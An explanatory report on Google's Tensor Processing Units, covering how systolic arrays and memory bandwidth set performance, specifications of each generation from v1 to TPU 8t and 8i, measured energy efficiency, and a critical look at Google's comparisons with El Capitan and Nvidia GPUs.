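# Google's TPUs: Performance, Efficiency and Fleet Size by Generation

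## What is a TPU, and what do its headline figures measure?

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Google installed the first TPUs in its data centres in 2015. Ironwood, the seventh generation, followed in 2025, and Google introduced the first chips of an eighth in 2026. Google runs its own products on TPUs, including Search, Maps and the Gemini models, and rents TPUs to customers through its cloud business.

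Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, and adds up the products. Training sets the weights, and inference is the use of the finished network. Most of the work in both is matrix multiplication, which consists of many of these weighted sums. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, describes a TPU as basically a matrix-multiplication core attached to a stack of fast memory.

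### Why Google built one, and how it differs from a GPU

Google had discussed special-purpose chips since 2006 but always decided against them, because the few programs that would have benefited could run almost for free on spare capacity. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), Google changed course in 2013, when it projected that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It started a rush project to build an inference chip, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip, sold mainly by Nvidia, that most neural networks ran on. Google designed, manufactured and deployed the new chip in 15 months, and continued to buy GPUs for training.

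GPUs and ordinary processors have to run many kinds of program, so they use transistors and energy for caches, thread scheduling and other machinery that raises average speed. TPU v1 left out nearly all of that machinery. Its control logic took up 2% of the chip's area, and software decided in advance when data would move. Later TPUs kept this approach. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) argues that two large cores are much easier to program than many small ones. The design is less flexible, though, and matrices smaller than the TPU's multiplication unit leave part of it idle.

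Each TPU links directly to its four or six nearest neighbours, whereas Nvidia's H100 GPUs can form groups of up to 256 in which any chip reaches any other in a single hop. Data takes longer to travel between distant TPUs, but How To Scale Your Model calls the TPU arrangement dramatically cheaper and simpler to wire. It also extends to far larger groups, because the number of links per chip stays the same as the group grows.

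### The systolic array

The multiplication unit is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each hold one multiplier and one adder. In TPU v1 the grid measured 256 by 256. It works like this:

1. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid, one weight per cell, and the weights stay put.
2. Input numbers enter at the left edge, each row starting slightly after the one above it, and move one cell to the right with every tick of the clock.
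3. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its own weight, adds the product to a running sum arriving from the cell above, and passes the new sum down.
4. Finished sums drop out at the bottom. Once the grid is full, 256 of them emerge per tick.

Meanwhile, the next block of weights loads into a second set of slots, so the grid does not have to stop between blocks.

The design is meant to save energy. Reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes far more power than multiplying it, so a systolic array uses each number it reads across a whole row of cells. According to Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, each fetched number is reused more than 100 times, and overhead energy per operation falls more than tenfold. The idea of a systolic array dates from the 1970s.

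The grid also fixes the chip's peak speed. TPU v1 has 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells. Each performs two operations per tick, a multiplication and an addition, and the clock ticks 700 million times a second:

65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

For a chip with several arrays, the calculation also multiplies by the number of arrays. TPU v2 has two arrays of 128 by 128 and a peak of 46 trillion operations per second, which again implies a 700 MHz clock. Such a figure can be calculated from the design without running a program, and it assumes that every cell does useful work on every tick.

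### Four figures, and the limit that memory sets

Google describes its TPUs mainly by four numbers. Peak FLOP/s is the rate just derived (a FLOP is a floating-point operation; for whole-number arithmetic the unit is OP/s). Bandwidth is how fast data can move between the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside it in the package. Performance per watt is a speed divided by a power. In *Ironwood* (2025), which announced the chip of that name, Google divided peak speed by thermal design power (TDP), the power that a chip's cooling and electrical supply have to handle. Pod size is the number of TPUs that Google's dedicated chip-to-chip network can join into one machine. An Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips at 4,614 trillion FLOP/s each, which gives the advertised 42.5 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is a billion billion operations per second).

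Peak speed and bandwidth have to be read together, because either can limit how fast a program runs. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* estimates a calculation's arithmetic time as its operations divided by peak speed, and its data-transfer time as the bytes it moves divided by bandwidth. A well-written program does both at once, so the slower of the two determines how long it takes. The program is memory-bound if data transfer is slower, which leaves the arithmetic units waiting, and compute-bound otherwise.

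The boundary is a property of the chip:

peak FLOP/s ÷ memory bandwidth = operations the chip can do per byte it fetches

For TPU v5e this is 197 trillion operations per second divided by 0.82 trillion bytes per second, or about 240 operations per byte. A calculation that does fewer operations for each byte it fetches cannot reach the chip's peak, however good the code. If a language model stores each weight in two bytes and the chip processes B tokens (fragments of text) together, it uses each fetched weight for B multiplications and B additions, or B operations per byte. It therefore needs a batch of about 240 tokens to keep v5e's arrays busy.

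TPU v1 shows how much this can matter. It used DDR3 memory, not HBM, and its bandwidth was only 34 gigabytes per second, which put its boundary at about 2,700 operations per byte. (The 2017 paper gives 1,350 because it counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation.) One of Google's most heavily used networks did only 200 multiply-adds per byte of weights, so memory bandwidth limited it to 13.6 trillion operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion, while the chip's peak was 92 trillion. A convolutional network, a type that reuses each weight many times, did 2,888 multiply-adds per byte and reached 86 trillion operations per second on the same chip. Larger batches would have helped the first network, but its developers required answers within 7 milliseconds. A batch of 200 just met that limit, and a batch of 250 took 10 milliseconds.

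The same engineers then simulated a redesigned TPU v1. Raising the clock speed by 50% made almost no difference to performance on average, while memory with about five times the bandwidth made the chip 2.6 times as fast (geometric mean). Google used high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from TPU v2 on.

### Number formats

A peak figure also depends on how many bits each number occupies. Three formats recur in TPU specifications.

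INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits, which allows 256 different values. Engineers convert a trained network's weights to INT8 by rounding, and the result is usually good enough for inference. An 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one.

BF16 is a 16-bit format for floating-point numbers, which are a binary version of scientific notation. It has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (which sets the range of magnitudes) and 7 for the fraction (which sets the precision). The older 16-bit standard, FP16, has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. Google introduced BF16 with TPU v2 after finding that range matters more than precision for neural networks. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format with 4 or 5 exponent bits.

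Narrower number formats need smaller circuits and fewer bytes, so many chips process them at twice the rate. TPU v5e peaks at 197 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 394 trillion in INT8, so its peak is ambiguous unless the format is given. Even "8-bit" is not always specific enough. For TPU v5p, How To Scale Your Model lists 918 trillion operations per second in INT8, but Jouppi and colleagues in 2026 list only 459 trillion for 8-bit floating point, the same as for BF16, because v5p has no native FP8 hardware and has to emulate it. The same difference appears at pod level, where The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* lists v5p peaks of 8.22 exaOP/s in INT8 and 4.11 exaFLOP/s in BF16. GPU makers also quote rates "with sparsity", which are twice as high but hold only for matrices with zeros in a prescribed pattern.

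### Ironwood and El Capitan

When Google announced Ironwood in April 2025, it wrote that a full pod's 42.5 exaFLOP/s was more than 24 times the compute power of El Capitan, then the world's top-ranked supercomputer, which it put at 1.7 exaFLOP/s. Google did not give the number format for either figure. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the Ironwood figure was in FP8 and the El Capitan figure in FP64, the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations rely on. FP64 carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, compared with roughly one for FP8.

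There is a second mismatch. El Capitan's number is a measurement, taken while the machine solved an enormous system of equations in the High Performance Linpack (HPL) test, and Ironwood's is a theoretical peak. The gap between the two kinds of figure is large even within one format: TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), the standard ranking of supercomputers, has El Capitan at 1.809 exaFLOP/s measured and 2.821 at peak. (It now stands second, behind China's LineShine.)

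One can redo the comparison using both machines' FP8 peaks. AMD lists an FP8 peak of 1.96 quadrillion FLOP/s for its MI300A, the processor in El Capitan, which is 16 times the chip's 122.6 trillion FLOP/s peak for FP64 matrix arithmetic. ITdaily's *How Google Lies About the Power of Its Latest Chips* counts 43,808 of these processors in El Capitan, which gives the machine an FP8 peak of about 86 exaFLOP/s. TechRadar's *Google says its AI behemoth is 24x faster than the world's best* quotes the analyst Timothy Prickett Morgan, who called Google's comparison "perfectly silly" and calculated 87 exaFLOP/s from a slightly higher processor count.

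At FP8 precision, El Capitan has about twice the peak of an Ironwood pod, rather than one twenty-fourth of it. But El Capitan has nearly five times as many chips, and Ironwood's FP8 peak per chip is 2.4 times as high. Neither machine would sustain these rates on real work. ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings* reported that El Capitan reached 16.7 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP, a version of the HPL test that permits lower-precision arithmetic in intermediate steps. By August 2025 Google's engineers were stating the number format with their peak figure. *Ironwood*, the conference slides by Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025), gives 42.5 exaflops "using FP8 precision".

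### Power and utilisation

Data-centre operators use TDP to decide how much cooling and electrical capacity to install. Their electricity bills depend on average power, which is usually lower. TPU v1 had a TDP of 75 watts, but it drew about 40 watts when busy and 28 when idle. At a tenth of full load, it still used 88% of its full-load power.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. Across six production networks, TPU v1 averaged 21.4 trillion operations per second, or 23% of its peak. Memory was the main cause of the shortfall. However, one image network performed enough operations per byte that memory should not have limited it in theory, and it still reached only 14.1 trillion operations per second, partly because some of its layers were too shallow to fill the grid.

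Efficiency figures depend heavily on which measures of speed and power are used. For TPU v1, dividing peak speed by TDP gives about 1.2 trillion operations per second per watt. Dividing peak speed by busy power gives 2.3, and dividing average achieved speed by busy power gives roughly 0.5. Jouppi and colleagues acknowledge that their efficiency chart for TPU v2 to Ironwood uses peak speed and TDP, although Google colleagues had recommended using speed and power measured on production workloads.

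Modern chips can come much closer to their peaks on large matrix multiplications. How To Scale Your Model puts TPUs at around 95% of peak in normal use and Nvidia's H100 and B200 at 80–85%, though these figures are a rule of thumb from Google researchers, not a published test. Whole training runs involve much work other than multiplication. Google also reports "goodput", the share of time a training run spends making useful progress rather than recovering from failures, which was 93% for Gemini 2.5 on TPU v5p. A run can have high goodput and low utilisation, because it still makes progress when its chips spend half their time waiting for memory.

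### The generations

Google uses one numbering scheme for chips built for different jobs. The years below for the large training chips come from Jouppi and colleagues, and the year for v5e comes from an anonymous compilation, *Why TPUs (systolic arrays) very fast at matmuls*.

| Group | Chips |
|---|---|
| Inference chips | v1 (2015), v4i (a sibling of v4, also called "v4 lite") |
| Smaller chips, in pods of up to 256 | v5e (2023), Trillium or v6e (2024) |
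| Large training chips | v2 (2017), v3 (2018), v4 (2021), v5p (2023), Ironwood (2025) |

TPUs do not divide strictly into training and inference chips. Google's engineers describe Trillium as focused on inference, but Google Cloud also offers it for training on its current product page, *Tensor Processing Units*. Google marketed Ironwood as its first TPU designed specifically for inference, although v1 was also designed for inference, and Google's engineers count Ironwood among the training supercomputers. The eighth generation has separate chips for training (8t) and inference (8i), plus two variants, 8tx and 8i Max. Google Cloud still lists all four as "coming soon".

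Dates need the same care as formats, because a TPU can enter service before or after Google announces it. Google began using TPU v1 in its data centres in 2015 but didn't reveal it until May 2016, so a count starting from the announcement would miss the first TPUs. Ironwood's announcement came first, in April 2025. Google's engineers described large-scale deployment as under way that August, and Marini (2025), in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, said it was "here" in late November.

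## How much faster and more efficient has each generation become?

A full Ironwood pod has about 3,600 times the peak speed of a full pod of TPU v2, the first TPU Google built for training. Its peak speed per watt of TDP is about 29 times as high. Both figures compare Ironwood's FP8 rate with v2's BF16 rate, and using BF16 for both would halve them.

In the table below, the rows for v2, v3, v4, v5p and Ironwood follow the 2026 paper by Jouppi and colleagues. The memory figures for v5e come from *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* by Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), and those for Trillium come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. The chip figures for TPU 8t and 8i come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* by Gupta and Mugazambi (2026). The 8 GiB memory figure for v1 comes from a personal page, *Google TPUs Series*. Pod peak is the chip's peak multiplied by the pod size. FP4 is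 a 4-bit floating-point format.

| Chip | Year | Peak per chip (trillion operations/s) | HBM capacity | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Chips per pod | Pod peak (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2015 | 92 INT8 | none (8 GiB DDR3) | 34 | no pod | no pod |
| v2 | 2017 | 46 BF16 | 16 GiB | 700 | 256 | 0.012 BF16 |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 BF16 | 32 GiB | 900 | 1,024 | 0.13 BF16 |
| v4 | 2021 | 275 BF16 | 32 GiB | 1,200 | 4,096 | 1.1 BF16 |
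| v5e | 2023 | 197 BF16, 394 INT8 | 16 GiB | 819 | 256 | 0.05 BF16 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 BF16 | 96 GiB | 2,765 | 8,960 | 4.1 BF16 |
| Trillium (v6e) | 2024 | 918 BF16 | 32 GiB | 1,638 | 256 | 0.24 BF16 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 BF16, 4,614 FP8 | 192 GiB | 7,300 | 9,216 | 21.3 BF16, 42.5 FP8 |
| TPU 8t | announced 2026 | 12,600 FP4 | 216 GB | 6,528 | 9,600 | 121 FP4 |
| TPU 8i | announced 2026 | 10,100 FP4 | 288 GB | 8,601 | 1,152 | 11.6 FP4 |

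Google's own sources differ slightly. Google Cloud lists 7,380 GB/s for Ironwood and 95 GiB for v5p, and Schneider and colleagues date v4's deployment to 2020. There is also a labelling error in the table that Jouppi and colleagues published. Its row for total pod memory gives the unit as petabytes, but the values, from 4 for v2 to 1,769 for Ironwood, are terabytes. (9,216 chips with 192 GiB each hold about 1.77 petabytes, which is the figure in the paper's text.)

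### The 3,600-fold rise

The headline figure is the product of two ratios:

36 times as many chips × 100 times the peak per chip ≈ 3,600

The first ratio is 9,216 ÷ 256. The second is 4,614 ÷ 46, which compares FP8 with BF16. Ironwood's BF16 peak is 2,307 trillion FLOP/s, or 50 times v2's, and using it lowers the pod ratio to about 1,800. TPU v2 had no faster 8-bit mode, so the larger figure compares each machine's best rate. But only users whose models tolerate 8-bit arithmetic get the extra factor of two.

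Other claimed gains are also doubled by comparing the newer chip's FP8 performance with the older chip's BF16 performance. insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025) repeated Google's statement that Ironwood has ten times v5p's peak performance. That ratio compares 4,614 teraflops per chip in FP8 with 459 in BF16. With both chips in BF16, the ratio is about five.

Jouppi and colleagues describe the 3,600-fold rise as compound growth of nearly 100% a year. This seems wrong, because doubling every year for eight years gives only a 256-fold rise. The actual rate is about 178% a year, or 155% in BF16.

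### How optical switches made large pods workable

In v2 and v3 pods, fixed cables joined the chips into a two-dimensional torus, a grid in which every row and column closes into a ring. A job that needed 128 chips had to wait until 128 adjacent chips were idle. Nobody could use a v3 pod until Google had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable.

Failures become a serious problem as pods grow. Every four Ironwood chips depend on one CPU host, an ordinary computer that feeds them data, so a full pod relies on 2,304 hosts. If each host works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all of them work at once only about 10% of the time.

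Since v4, Google has built its large pods from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips. Each cube fits in one rack with its hosts and has 16 optical links on every face. The links run to optical circuit switches, where tiny mirrors steer light from one fibre to another and can change the connections within milliseconds. Each link shares a switch with its counterpart on the opposite face, so a cube's 96 links reach 48 switches. The switch can join the two links to form a ring within the cube, or connect them to other cubes to form a longer ring. Each v4 switch has 128 working ports, enough for two links from each of 64 cubes, and 64 cubes of 64 chips make the 4,096-chip pod.

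Google can now assemble a torus from any idle cubes, leave out a broken one, and start using each rack as soon as it is ready. This also explains why Ironwood's pod size is not a power of two. Its 9,216 chips make up 144 cubes. Four jobs of 2,048 chips, a popular size, use 128 cubes and leave 16 as spares.

### Speed has outgrown memory bandwidth

Each chip's bandwidth rose about tenfold from v2 to Ironwood, while its BF16 peak rose fiftyfold. This has raised the number of operations per byte at which a program stops being memory-bound:

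- TPU v2: 46 ÷ 0.700 = 66
- TPU v4: 275 ÷ 1.200 = 229
- TPU v5p: 459 ÷ 2.765 = 166
- Trillium: 918 ÷ 1.638 = 560
- Ironwood: 2,307 ÷ 7.300 = 316

With two-byte weights, these ratios are also roughly the batch sizes, in tokens, that a language model needs to keep each chip busy. A batch of 66, enough for v2, would leave most of Ironwood's arithmetic units idle. In FP8, Ironwood's ratio doubles to 632, but each weight takes up one byte instead of two, so the required batch stays at about 316.

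Trillium has twice v5p's peak speed but only 59% of its memory bandwidth, so it suits work with large batches. With small batches, where memory bandwidth limits speed, a v5p chip could generate text up to 1.7 times as fast as a Trillium chip.

### Peak speed per watt

Jouppi and colleagues do not publish the power of an Ironwood pod, but they give each pod's TDP as a multiple of v2's. Dividing relative peak speed by relative TDP gives the efficiency gain:

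| Chip and format | Pod peak (v2 = 1) | Pod TDP (v2 = 1) | Peak per TDP watt (v2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v3, BF16 | 10.7 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| v4, BF16 | 96 | 20 | 4.8 |
| v5p, BF16 | 349 | 67 | 5.2 |
| Ironwood, BF16 | 1,806 | 123 | 14.7 |
| Ironwood, FP8 | 3,611 | 123 | 29.4 |

(The paper's figures are 1.8, 4.9, 5.2 and 29.3; the differences are apparently due to rounding.) From v5p to Ironwood, efficiency rose 5.6-fold with the change of format and 2.8-fold without it.

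Google wrote in its tenth annual environmental report that Ironwood uses "nearly 30 times less energy" than its first Cloud TPU, the v2. That can only be true per operation, since an Ironwood pod's TDP is 123 times that of a v2 pod.

Google also says Ironwood's performance per watt is twice Trillium's. Trillium is no faster in FP8 than in BF16, so if Google used Ironwood's FP8 peak for this comparison too, the two chips are about equally efficient in BF16.

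### Efficiency in use

Peak and TDP are both design figures. Google has also measured the energy that its chips use on real work, as part of a study of their carbon emissions. For five-minute intervals across the TPU fleet, Schneider and colleagues recorded how many floating-point operations each machine performed and how much power it drew, host included. They divided emissions by operations to get a measure called compute carbon intensity (CCI), in grams of CO2-equivalent per exaFLOP (here an amount of work, a billion billion operations). CCI has an embodied part, which covers manufacturing, transport and data-centre construction, and an operational part, which covers electricity. The operational part is a restatement of measured efficiency:

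operational CCI = emissions per unit of electricity ÷ measured performance per watt

In the 2025 study, for example, v5p used 1.65 kilowatt-hours per exaFLOP. At 366 grams per kilowatt-hour, Google's 2023 average before credit for clean-energy purchases, that is 604 grams per exaFLOP, close to the study's figure of 605. CCI can also be used to estimate a rough total for a training run. For training the language model GPT-3 on v5p, Jouppi and colleagues calculate 83 million grams, which is 83 tonnes, but they mistakenly convert it to 83 million tonnes.

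Huang and Patterson (2026), in *AI infrastructure efficiency*, repeated the measurement in January 2026 and included Ironwood. Operational CCI, again before credit for clean-energy purchases, was 793 grams per exaFLOP for v4, 712 for v5p and 195 for Ironwood. Operational emissions per operation were therefore 1.1 times as high for v4 as for v5p, and 3.7 times as high for v5p as for Ironwood. Huang and Patterson applied the same emissions factor to every chip, so these ratios are also the gains in measured performance per watt.

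The 3.7-fold gain lies between the peak-based figures of 2.8 and 5.6. It may exceed 2.8 partly because average power rose less than TDP. Huang and Patterson report that Ironwood chips actually perform five times as many operations as v5p chips, in line with the BF16 peaks. If they counted operations the same way for both results, average power per chip (including its share of the host) rose by a factor of only about 1.4, while TDP per chip rose by a factor of 1.8.

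Fleet measurements also depend on how busy the chips are, because an idle machine still draws power. Between October 2024 and January 2026, v5e's total CCI fell by 43% although the chip had not changed. Huang and Patterson attribute this to a 72% rise in average utilisation. To try to correct for such effects, the 2025 study reweighted the data so that similar chips had similar shares of busy time, which reduced v5p's advantage over v4 from 24% to 16%.

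The study's data also allow an estimate of average utilisation. In the study, a v5p chip's operational emissions total 11,532 kg over six years. At 605 grams per exaFLOP, that is about 19,000 exaFLOP, or an average of 101 trillion operations per second, 22% of peak. The same calculation gives 17% for v4 and about 10% for v5e and Trillium. These averages include idle hours, so a well-tuned training run would achieve considerably higher utilisation.

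Running the same job on two chips gives a cleaner comparison. Schneider and colleagues did this with two language-model training jobs on v5e and Trillium, using 32 machines each time. Trillium has 4.7 times v5e's peak speed, but it completed training steps only 2.9 times as fast in one job and 2.5 times as fast in the other. Its machines also drew over 80% more power, so energy per step fell by only 36% and 26%, respectively. Google Cloud advertises Trillium as 67% more energy-efficient than v5e, which would mean 40% less energy for the same work.

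### Why v5p gained little and Ironwood gained a lot

TPU v4 and v5p have the same number of multipliers, in eight arrays of 128 by 128. Their peak speeds imply clock rates of about 1.05 and 1.75 GHz, so the 67% gain in peak speed came entirely from a faster clock. This is an inefficient way to gain speed, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and power rises with the square of the voltage. TPU v5p also has three times the HBM, 2.3 times the bandwidth, four times the on-chip memory and twice the bandwidth per chip-to-chip link. All of these can draw power without raising peak speed.

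The extra memory probably helped real programs. By the estimate above, v5p actually performed 2.2 times as much work as v4, a larger gain than in peak speed. But power per chip, including the host's share, rose to 1.9 times v4's, so the efficiency gain measured in the 2025 study was only 17%.

Ironwood gained a factor of two in peak speed from native FP8. Its arrays are also larger, at 256 by 256 for BF16, and use each fetched number in more cells. Schneider and colleagues partly attribute Trillium's big improvement to larger arrays, and the same probably applies to Ironwood. The listed arrays cannot account for all of Ironwood's BF16 peak, since four of that size would need an implausible 4.4 GHz clock to reach it. Newer manufacturing technology presumably contributed too. In its study, Google gives v4's process as 7-nanometre but withholds v5p's, so outsiders cannot separate the effects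 of better transistors and better design.

Huang and Patterson credit FP8, better scheduling and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Mixture-of-experts models are a doubtful explanation, because they save energy by needing fewer operations per token, while CCI measures emissions per operation. According to the 2025 study, an algorithm that only reduces the number of operations should ideally leave CCI unchanged.

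### Ironwood's undisclosed TDP

Google has not published a TDP for Ironwood, but the relative pod figures allow an estimate. In a 2021 paper, *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, its engineers gave TDPs of 280 watts for v2 and 450 watts for v3. An Ironwood pod has 123 times the TDP of a v2 pod and 36 times as many chips:

280 W × 123 ÷ 36 ≈ 960 W per chip

This method can be tested on v3, whose TDP per chip is published. A v3 pod has 5.6 times the TDP of a v2 pod and four times as many chips, which gives 392 watts per chip, 13% below the published figure. If the Ironwood estimate is too low by the same percentage, the chip's TDP is about 1,100 watts.

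The CPU hosts may be responsible. If pod TDP includes them, v3 pods look more efficient than their chips are, because each v3 host served eight chips and each v2 host only four. Ironwood has four chips per host, like v2, so its error could be smaller.

Outside figures fall on both sides of this estimate. insideHPC's *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU* (2025) put a full pod at nearly 10 megawatts, or at most 1,085 watts per chip, which may well include hosts and other equipment. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives roughly 600 watts per chip. If that is a TDP, it is hard to reconcile with Google's ratios, because v2's TDP would then be only about 176 watts. It is more plausible as an average draw, which can be well below TDP. For v5p, the measured average was 331 watts, while the same method gives a TDP of about 540.

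### TPU 8t and 8i

Google announced the training chip 8t and the inference chip 8i in April 2026. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat promised that both would be generally available later that year. According to Google Cloud, neither was by mid-November, so their specifications are still Google's targets.

Google says that an 8t pod delivers nearly three times the compute of an Ironwood pod, but this again compares different formats, 121 exaFLOP/s in FP4 against 42.5 in FP8. Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4 doubles the matrix units' throughput. If that means double the FP8 rate, an 8t pod reaches about 60 exaFLOP/s in FP8, or 1.4 times Ironwood. Google also claims up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt for both chips, but doesn't give the format or the workload.

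TPU 8t has 12.5% more memory than Ironwood but about 11% less bandwidth. With FP4 weights, it needs a batch of about 480 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with about 290 for 8i. That fits 8t's role in training, which usually processes many tokens at once, and 8i's role in running models such as chatbots, which have to answer quickly.

The 8i also replaces the torus with Boardfly, a new Google layout. In a torus of 1,024 chips, data may need 16 hops to reach the farthest chip. Boardfly cuts the maximum to seven by linking four-chip boards into groups of eight boards and joining up to 36 groups through optical switches. A complete pod contains 1,152 chips, but at most 1,024 are active at a time, so its usable peak is about 10.3 exaFLOP/s rather than the 11.6 in the table.

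Google has released few details of 8tx and 8i Max, the two variants it added in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, 8tx uses the same silicon as 8t, and 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package. That implies a peak of about 20,200 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 for 8i Max.

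## Do Google's comparisons with rival chips hold up?

Google's two best-known comparisons with Nvidia chips, for TPU v1 in 2017 and TPU v4 in 2023, are broadly sound for the chips and programs Google tested, but their headline ranges are easy to misread. Results from later tests of newer chips conflict, largely because of what the testers paid for each chip.

### TPU v1 against a CPU and a GPU

In the 2017 paper, Jouppi and colleagues compared TPU v1 with Intel's Haswell E5-2699 v3, an 18-core server processor, and with one of the two chips on Nvidia's K80 card. All three were in Google's data centres in 2015. The tests used six neural networks from Google's services: two multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of layers), two LSTMs (which process sequences such as sentences) and two convolutional networks. These three types made up 95% of the TPUs' work.

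The paper's abstract says that the TPU was about 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPU or CPU, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. These ranges look like margins of uncertainty, but the low end is the result against the K80 and the high end is the result against Haswell. Both also depend on how one averages the six networks and whether one counts the CPU host:

| TPU v1's advantage | Over K80 | Over Haswell |
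|---|---|---|
| Speed, all networks counted equally | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| Speed, weighted by Google's use | 15.3 | 29.2 |
| Performance per watt with host, counted equally | 14 | 17 |
| Performance per watt with host, weighted | 16 | 34 |
| Performance per watt without host, counted equally | 25 | 41 |
| Performance per watt without host, weighted | 29 | 83 |

The abstract uses the weighted averages and leaves out the host server's power. Weighting is reasonable, since Google knew how much it used each network. Counting the host, which a TPU needs in order to run, roughly halves the efficiency advantage, though leaving it out makes sense for a company deciding what to add to servers it already owns. Speedups on individual networks varied much more than the averages. The TPU was 60 times as fast as the K80 on one perceptron and no faster on one of the LSTMs.

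The performance-per-watt ratios match the TDPs of whole servers: 861 watts with four TPUs, 1,838 with eight K80 chips and 504 with two Haswells. Using the servers' measured power when busy would have raised the TPU's weighted average advantage over the K80, host included, from 16 times to about 20.

The 7-millisecond response-time limit on the first perceptron widened the TPU's lead over the K80. To meet it, the K80 could process only 16 inputs at a time, which held it to 37% of its highest throughput, while the TPU reached 80% of its own. The TPU was 17 times as fast as the K80 under the limit, but only 7.7 times as fast when both ran at their highest throughput. Services that answer users directly need such limits, but jobs like sorting stored photographs overnight do not.

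Haswell was also at a disadvantage because its programs used floating-point arithmetic, while the TPU's used 8-bit integers. Google's engineers wrote 8-bit code for one network on the CPU, and it ran about 3.5 times as fast. They estimated that the same gain on all six networks would cut the TPU's efficiency advantage from 41-to-83-fold to 12-to-24-fold. They also switched off the K80's Boost mode, which raises its clock speed, but this mattered less. On the one network they tested, Boost made the K80 1.4 times as fast and raised its power use 1.3-fold.

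### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded within a week. He pointed out that Nvidia had designed the K80's architecture in 2009 and never optimised it for deep learning (Tyson, 2017, *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison*). Nvidia's newer P40 was 26 times as fast as the K80 at inference. Google had put the TPU at 13 times the K80's speed, so the P40 appeared to be twice as fast as the TPU.

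That calculation mixes two tests. According to The Next Platform's *Does Google’s TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*, Nvidia ran GoogLeNet, a public image-recognition network, whereas the TPU's 13 is an average over Google's six networks. On Google's two convolutional networks, the closest match to GoogLeNet, the TPU was 25 and 26 times as fast as the K80, so the P40 and the TPU were probably about equally fast on that kind of work. The Next Platform also listed GoogLeNet speeds of 560,000 inferences per second for the P40 and 280,000 for the TPU, but the TPU figure is Google's result for a perceptron.

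The P40 also had a TDP of 250 watts, against the TPU's 75. Even at twice the TPU's speed, it would have delivered 40% less performance per watt of TDP. Nvidia's smaller P4 was a closer rival, with the same TDP as the TPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU* used Nvidia's figures for the P40 to estimate that the P4 might be slightly slower than the TPU.

Jouppi and colleagues had anticipated the objection about newer GPUs, noting that the P40 wasn't available in early 2015 and used a 16-nanometre process, while the TPU used a 28-nanometre one. They also pointed to their simulated TPU with faster memory, which would have drawn only about 10 more watts. Huang's reply shows that by 2017 a buyer could get a GPU in the TPU's range that could also train networks, but it does not undermine the 2015 comparison.

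Neither Google nor Nvidia settled which chip was cheaper for the same performance. The Next Platform put the P40's street price at about $4,700, and Ian Buck of Nvidia argued that a given amount of performance should cost far less on a GPU. Google did not publish the TPU's cost and used performance per watt as a stand-in for it.

### TPU v4 against the A100

In *TPU v4* (2023), Google's engineers reported that v4 was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 in systems of similar size and used 1.3 to 1.9 times less power. The speeds come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite in which chip makers and their customers submit their own results. Its training tests time how long a system takes to train a given network to a set quality. The range rests on two of them, BERT (a language model) and ResNet (an image classifier), and Google measured power on the same two:

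| | BERT | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the speed comparison | 4,096 of each | 4,096 v4, 4,216 A100 |
| Speed of v4 (A100 = 1) | 1.15 | 1.67 |
| Chips in each power test | 64 | 64 |
| Average power per A100 | 380 W | 273 W |
| Average power per v4 | 197 W | 206 W |
| A100 power ÷ v4 power | 1.93 | 1.33 |

TPU v4 had its smaller speed advantage and larger power advantage on BERT, and the reverse on ResNet. Multiplying the speed advantage by the power saving gives about 2.2 times the performance per watt on both benchmarks. The low ends of the two published ranges come from different benchmarks, as do the high ends, so multiplying low by low and high by high gives a misleadingly wide range of 1.6 to 3.2. The 2.2 figure is also approximate, because it combines speeds at about 4,096 chips with power at 64.

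#### How v4 won with a lower peak

The A100's BF16 peak is 312 trillion operations per second and v4's is 275. However, the A100 reaches 312 only at its top clock speed of 1,410 MHz. When Google ran BERT on it, Nvidia's power-capping software held the average to 1,280 MHz:

312 × 1,280 ÷ 1,410 ≈ 283 trillion operations per second

That leaves v4's available peak only 3% below the A100's. v4 finished BERT 1.15 times as fast, so it must have used a share of its available peak about 1.2 times as large as the A100 did.

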